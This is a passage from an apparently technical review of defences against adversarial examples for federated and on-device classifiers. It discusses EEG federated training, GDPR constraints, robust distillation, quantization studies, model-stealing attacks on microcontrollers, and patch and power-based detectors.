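Some combinations of privacy and robust training do better. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) combines differential privacy with training for shifted data. At moderate privacy budgets, its method was the most accurate of the private methods tested on simulated industrial faults. This training addresses changed conditions rather than an attacker who chooses the worst permitted change. None of these experiments adds privacy noise to federated PGD training, so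 the total loss of accuracy from combining the two is unknown. In CIFAR-10 tests by Song and colleagues, PGD training alone lowered clean accuracy by eight points.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Many methods protect each example separately, but someone with 300 similar photographs of the same child needs protection for all of them together, which takes more noise.

### A brain-computer interface without these protections

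*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) applies federated adversarial training to electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The classifiers recognise, for example, which hand a person imagines moving. EEG can reveal mental illness, which is a good reason to keep the recordings private. The recordings also differ a lot between people, yet a useful model has to work for a new user without calibration.

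In *SAFE*, each person is a client, and a trusted institution such as a hospital runs the server. The client alters its recordings with only one FGSM step because it has little computing power. Before computing the update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Each client also keeps its own batch normalisation during training, and the model recomputes the mean and variance for every batch, including batches from a new user.

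Jia and colleagues tested this on five datasets with 8 to 14 people each, always leaving out one person for testing. These are the results for the hardest dataset, which has six kinds of imagined movement, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time:

| Federated training | Unaltered recordings | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.53% | 10.28% | 26.20% |
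| FGSM only | 26.11% | 20.27% | 25.51% |
| Own normalisation only | 42.27% | 12.94% | 40.85% |
| *SAFE*, all three parts | 41.86% | 27.75% | 41.32% |

FGSM training alone doubled accuracy under white-box attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by nine points. With the other two parts added, accuracy improved on both. The white-box attacks included AutoAttack, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation.

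Averaged over the five datasets, *SAFE* was also about 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered recordings than ordinary training on pooled data. This gain may come from its normalisation, which adapts to each new user, rather than from federation. The paper doesn't describe the centrally trained models as having this normalisation, though a developer could add it to them.

Jia and colleagues describe the privacy protection as strong, but it consists of keeping the recordings local and withholding the normalisation statistics. They used neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy and did not try to extract recordings from the updates. The two-step attack on images would not apply directly because a client with 480 recordings makes about 30 training steps between uploads. But each update comes from a single person's brain activity, so any leak would reveal information about that person.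 The design is reasonable if the hospital can be trusted with the updates. A commercial headset maker would need to add protections, and their effect on accuracy is unknown.

### What data protection law requires

Data protection law restricts cloud training but does not ban it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 6 requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and Article 5 limits use to stated purposes and to the data needed for them. Article 9 requires a further justification for health data. Chapter V restricts transfers outside the European Economic Area, but allows them to countries with adequate protection or with safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. A hospital that meets these conditions may therefore be able to upload scans lawfully.

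Federated training can still fall under the GDPR when the raw data stays on the device, because Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warns in its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that federated learning can indirectly expose the data used for local training, including through attacks on the updates. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, states that a finished model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, must be insignificant.

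An update from one known phone would probably be harder to classify as anonymous than a finished model, because the server can already identify the phone's owner. A company that relies on anonymity would have to show that reconstruction and membership inference attacks fail against its own system, and adversarial training makes that harder.

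## Defences prepared elsewhere and run on the device

A manufacturer can avoid most of the difficulties described so far by doing the adversarial training itself. It trains a robust model in a data centre on public or synthetic images, then shrinks the model and installs it on phones. Users' photographs stay on their phones, the phones do no training, and no server collects updates that could leak.

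Training the model centrally also takes little computation per user. The best model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained would take one phone about 15 years to train, or roughly five seconds for each of 100 million phones. The company can also train on far more images than any user owns, and if a test with AutoAttack shows that the model's robustness has collapsed, the company can restart training before release.

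### A small model taught by a large robust one

Distillation from a large network into a small one can recover some of the clean accuracy that small networks lose in adversarial training.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, put an attack inside the process. With S for the student, T for a robust teacher and y for the correct label, a simplified form of their loss is

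$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is the usual classification error, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and α balances the two terms. The change δ comes from running PGD against the student. Suppose the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 15% to "dog" for an unaltered photograph. The student has to assign nearly the same percentages for the altered photograph. This is probably easier for a small network than assigning 100% to "cat" everywhere within the perturbation limit. The teacher needs only one forward pass per image because PGD attacks only the student.

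Students trained this way were more robust than networks of the same design trained adversarially without a teacher. Some robustness carried over even when the student trained only on clean images, but FedET's poor result under AutoAttack shows that developers can't rely on this.

### When the user's pictures are different

If the user's pictures look different from the public images, the shipped model may be less accurate and less robust on them. Cai and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy with car photographs, though their networks had no adversarial training.

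Fine-tuning the shipped model on the user's unaltered photographs can make it more vulnerable to attack, because ordinary training includes no attacks and its loss does not penalise a drop in robustness. In *Sylva*'s second phase, which trains a few layers on clean images, the setting that favoured clean accuracy left the model more than five percentage points less accurate under PGD than the setting that protected robustness.

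How much robustness a model keeps depends on which weights the device trains. In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) froze a robust network and trained a new classifier on its features, using clean images. The new model kept the original network's robustness. An attack that barely changes the features can't greatly change the output of a linear layer with modest weights. To retrain the whole network without losing robustness, they added a penalty that kept its features close to the original ones.

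So retraining only the last layer protects robustness best and takes the least computation, but it adapts the model least. When that isn't enough, FGSM training is probably a better choice than retraining the whole model on clean images, since it takes only two thirds more computation.

### What compression does to a robust network

Pruning makes a model file much smaller but often no faster, because an ordinary chip gains little speed when the removed weights are scattered through the network. *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2021) compared robust pruning methods on a Jetson Xavier. The methods compressed a VGG-16 by up to 97 times, but they either did not speed it up much or made it considerably less robust.

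Their own method restructures a finished network without retraining it. A standard layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3-by-3 filters has a separate filter for every pair of channels. The replacement gives each input channel only a few filters, then mixes the results with 1-by-1 filters. For C input channels, M output channels, K-by-K filters and G filters in total, the computation shrinks to a fraction

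$$\frac{G\,(K^2+M)}{C\,K^2M}$$

of the original. With two filters per input channel, that is 23%. The program factorises each channel's weights, keeps the strongest parts, and gives more filters to channels where an error would be most likely to change the network's answer.

A ResNet-18 restructured like this was more robust than a MobileNet trained from scratch, at a similar speed. This gives manufacturers a reason to train a larger robust network and then shrink it.

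Many microcontrollers need quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, but published results conflict on whether it helps or harms robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag cite earlier work in which rounding a finished network made it more vulnerable. In the largest study of microcontroller networks, quantization seems to have had the opposite effect.

### Ten attacks on networks for microcontrollers

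In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three small networks in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. One classified CIFAR-10 images, one detected whether a person was in the picture, and one identified diseases of coffee plants. The researchers trained each network at full precision and then rounded it for TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for microcontrollers. They used ten attacks and six defences.

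White-box attacks can't run directly on the rounded networks, because the format has no exact gradients. Costa and Pinto therefore made those attacks against the 32-bit version and transferred them. They used the other attacks, which need only the network's outputs, both directly and by transfer. These are some of the accuracies for the undefended CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | 32-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
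| None | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, made against the tested version | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack, made against the 32-bit version | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool, made against the 32-bit version | 6.6% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, made against the 32-bit version | 7.1% | 9.8% |

The second row alone makes rounding look like a better defence than it is. The same kind of attack did far more damage when the researchers prepared it on the unrounded network. The 8-bit network was still vulnerable, but the direct attack had trouble finding the weakness.

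Rounding hides the gradient from an attacker. Suppose a layer can store only 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16. An attacker who changes a pixel slightly may move a value from 0.131 to 0.134, but the layer stores 0.13 both times. The output stays the same, so the attacker estimates a gradient of zero. A slightly larger change may push the value over a rounding threshold, and the output then jumps. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients from small changes to the input, 70.2% of the gradient entries were zero for the 32-bit network and 88.2% for the 8-bit one.

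Rounding also erases some very small changes. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input, so its examples lie just across the boundary between two classes, and rounding can move them back across it. An attacker can avoid this by making the change slightly larger.

Costa and Pinto conclude that rounding moves the decision boundaries further from the images on average. Part of their evidence is that the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted class, had to change images about seven times as much to fool the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. But the transferred AutoAttack examples fooled nearly as many images with changes an eighth that size, so smaller changes would have worked and Boundary did not find them. Its distances therefore reflect the difficulty of the search at least as much as the robustness of the network.

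Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, were able to compute attacks at each precision. When they trained and attacked a network at the same low precision, robust accuracy dropped noticeably. The disagreement in the literature therefore comes partly from differences in testing, since low precision looks protective only until the attacker gets a good gradient.

### Which defences survived rounding

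With PGD adversarial training, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 73.2% accuracy under transferred AutoAttack, compared with 9.8% without a defence. The average change that DeepFool needed to fool the network grew fivefold. Sinkhorn adversarial training, a variant that also penalises differences between the network's internal representations of clean and altered images, did about as well.

However, the 73.2% is not comparable with results at 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 1, AutoAttack changed colour values in this test by an average that rounds to 0.00, while 8/255 is about 0.03.

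Making the networks more robust also lowered their clean accuracy, by amounts that varied widely. With PGD training, the 8-bit networks lost one percentage point on coffee plants, six on CIFAR-10 and more than twelve on person detection, where accuracy fell from 91.0% to 78.5%. Guessing would score about 50% on that task, so a doorbell maker might well decide that the added robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

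Ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples made against other networks, left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8.2% under AutoAttack. Defensive distillation, an older method distinct from robust distillation, smooths a network's outputs without using any attack. It scored 65.7% under AutoAttack but 5.0% under C&W, an attack that searches for small changes by optimisation. The undefended network scored 5.6% under C&W, with changes of the same average size. Masked gradients are the most likely explanation for the higher AutoAttack score.

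The remaining two defences clean the input before it reaches the network. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colours and smooths the image. Pixel Defend rebuilds the image with a second, generative network, which was so heavy that the researchers could test it only on CIFAR-10. Both defences did well against small changes, but the tests used only examples made for undefended networks. A competent attacker would include the cleaning step in the attack, so these results are weak evidence that the defences work.

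This format also rules out adversarial training on the device, since the rounded network has no exact gradients. The manufacturer has to train at full precision and round afterwards. In every case Costa and Pinto tested, a defence that worked at full precision also worked after rounding.

### Stealing a copy first

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, argue that earlier tests made these networks look safe because the attacks did not suit the hardware. Their attacker has brief physical access to the device but cannot read its weights. The attack has two steps:

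1. The attacker feeds 50,000 unlabelled images into the sensor connection, records the class the device reports for each, and trains an ordinary 32-bit network on these answers.
2. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on this copy, which has proper gradients, and transfers the results to the device.

The copies agreed with the CIFAR-10 network on 83 to 84% of images. PGD examples with changes of up to 8/255 cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. Collecting the answers took 0.5 to 3.4 hours, depending on the board. The team estimated that Square Attack would have needed 9 to 136 hours.

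On person detection, PGD lowered accuracy only from 86.1% to 75.7%, and FGSM lowered it to 73.4%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the drops were small because a single boundary between two classes is harder to cross and gives the copy less to learn from.

The paper makes a stronger case for the danger than for its cause. Huckelberry and colleagues describe the weakness as specific to quantized hardware, yet the same attack cut the 32-bit network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost as much as on the quantized network. This attack therefore did not depend on rounding, although rounding did make the rival attacks fail. The rivals' figures also come from the 2024 study, where the per-pixel version of Square Attack changed colour values only about a third as much. That study had already cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8% with transferred AutoAttack, although its attacker had the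 original weights.

Both papers show that rounding alone is no defence, and the newer one shows that attackers can get past it without the weights. The newer paper did not test an adversarially trained network, so it gives no reason to doubt the defence that survived in 2024. An attacker with a rough copy of the network should normally do less damage than one with the network itself.

### Switching precision at random

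Fu and colleagues base a defence on their finding that an attack computed at one precision often fails when the same network runs at another, because the rounding errors differ.

One method picks a precision at random for each training batch, makes PGD adversarial examples at that precision, and updates the weights. Each precision has its own batch normalisation statistics, which makes attacks transfer between precisions even less well. On the device, the network picks a precision at random for each input. Robust accuracy rose by up to 24.48 percentage points. The device can also save energy by choosing low precisions more often.

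The method still includes adversarial training, but the manufacturer does it, so the user's phone needs no data and no training. The device does need a chip that runs many precisions efficiently, and the team designed one. TensorFlow Lite Micro offers only 8-bit and 16-bit precision, which gives the method few precisions to switch between.

Choosing the precision at random also protects less against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a device chooses among eight equally likely precisions, an attack built for one of them has about a 50% chance of encountering that precision within five tries, and a camera may process a road sign dozens of times. A better attack would look for one change to the input that works at every precision. Dbouk and Shanbhag mention as a warning an earlier defence called EMPIR, which combined networks of different precision. Other researchers broke it with attacks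 designed for its structure.

### Filtering out stickers

Standard adversarial training offers no particular protection against stickers, which exceed its perturbation limit. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, address stickers directly with a filter that needs no training and works with any network:

1. It cuts the image into overlapping windows about 50 pixels wide.
2. It measures how strongly the pixel values in each window depend on those in neighbouring windows. Adversarial patches tend to give unusually high values.
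3. It finds the most unusual windows with an isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly and looks for items that end up alone after a few cuts.
4. It simplifies those windows, keeping 85 to 90% of their information, and puts them back.

On a Jetson Orin, a well-known printed patch cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.6% to 3.0%, and the filter restored it to 67.95%. A vision transformer's accuracy recovered from almost zero to 78.1%. On one person-detection dataset, the filter raised the result from 14.28% to 92.86%, but these percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small.

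The filter is slow compared with the networks it protects. It took 0.20 seconds per image on the Orin, where ResNet-50 took 0.06, and 0.32 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano. For the larger images used in person detection, it took 1.4 seconds on the Nano. The filter runs on the main processor while the network runs on the graphics processor, but the filter still limits how many images the pair can handle. On the Orin that limit is five images a second, which is enough for a door camera but too few for a car. According to *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the overhead of filters like this on microcontrollers is still an open question.

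Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested only existing patches. Someone designing a new patch could add a penalty for the statistics that the filter detects, much as Eykholt's team penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The recovered accuracy has so far been shown only against attackers who don't know about the filter.

### Detecting attacks from power use

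An adversarial example activates a network's units in an unusual pattern, and a chip's power use depends on the numbers it processes. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) therefore uses power measurements to detect attacks on microcontrollers, without access to the model's internals. This would suit a company that has licensed a model but received it only as a program it can't inspect.

The company puts a small resistor in the chip's power line and records the voltage across it while the network processes normal inputs. For each class, it keeps one recording as a template and measures how closely the others match it. In use, the detector compares each new recording with the template for the class that the network predicted. It raises an alarm if fewer than one in 100,000 normal inputs would match that poorly.

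Paul and Zuzak tested the detector on two boards and three small networks, using adversarial examples generated with FGSM, PGD and C&W. Across 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. It needed only one recording per input.

Even with figures this good, a camera that processes ten images a second would produce a false alarm about every three hours at the chosen threshold. The detector also reacts to anything else that changes power use, including ageing hardware or an updated model, and the company then has to record new templates. Unfamiliar but harmless inputs, such as a user's unusual photographs, could also trigger it because they may activate the network in unusual ways.

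The three attacks in that test don't account for power use. An attacker with the model's weights could look for a change to the input that fools the network while keeping its activations close to normal. An alarm also only marks an answer as suspect, whereas a robust model might give the right one.

### Compared with training on the device

| Defence | Data needed from the user | Work on the device | Attackers in the tests |
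|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model trained elsewhere | None | None beyond running the model | Have the full weights; AutoAttack at 8/255 for many server models |
| Precision switching | None | Needs a chip with many precisions | In the transfer tests, have the weights but attack at the wrong precision |
| PatchBlock | None | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per classified image on Jetson boards | Use existing patches that ignore the filter |
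| AdvScan | None if the company has normal inputs for every class | Resistor, voltage recorder and one comparison per input | Use standard attacks that ignore power |
| FGSM fine-tuning on the device | Probably a few hundred labelled photographs | 5 units of computation per update | Have the full weights; AutoAttack on two of five datasets |

Shipping a robust model is the defence with the best evidence behind it and the least burden on the user. The company could also vary the copies between phones, as VeilNN does, so that an attack that works on one phone is less likely to work on others.

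Fine-tuning on the device is more an addition to the shipped model than an alternative to it. Zhao and Bagchi found FGSM stable on networks that were already robust, and those are practical to train only in a data centre. Fine-tuning on the phone then fits the model to its owner's pictures. Measuring the benefit would require adapting a robust public model to one person's photographs, once with attacks and once without, then running AutoAttack on the original and both adapted versions using new photographs from that person. None of the studies described here made that comparison.
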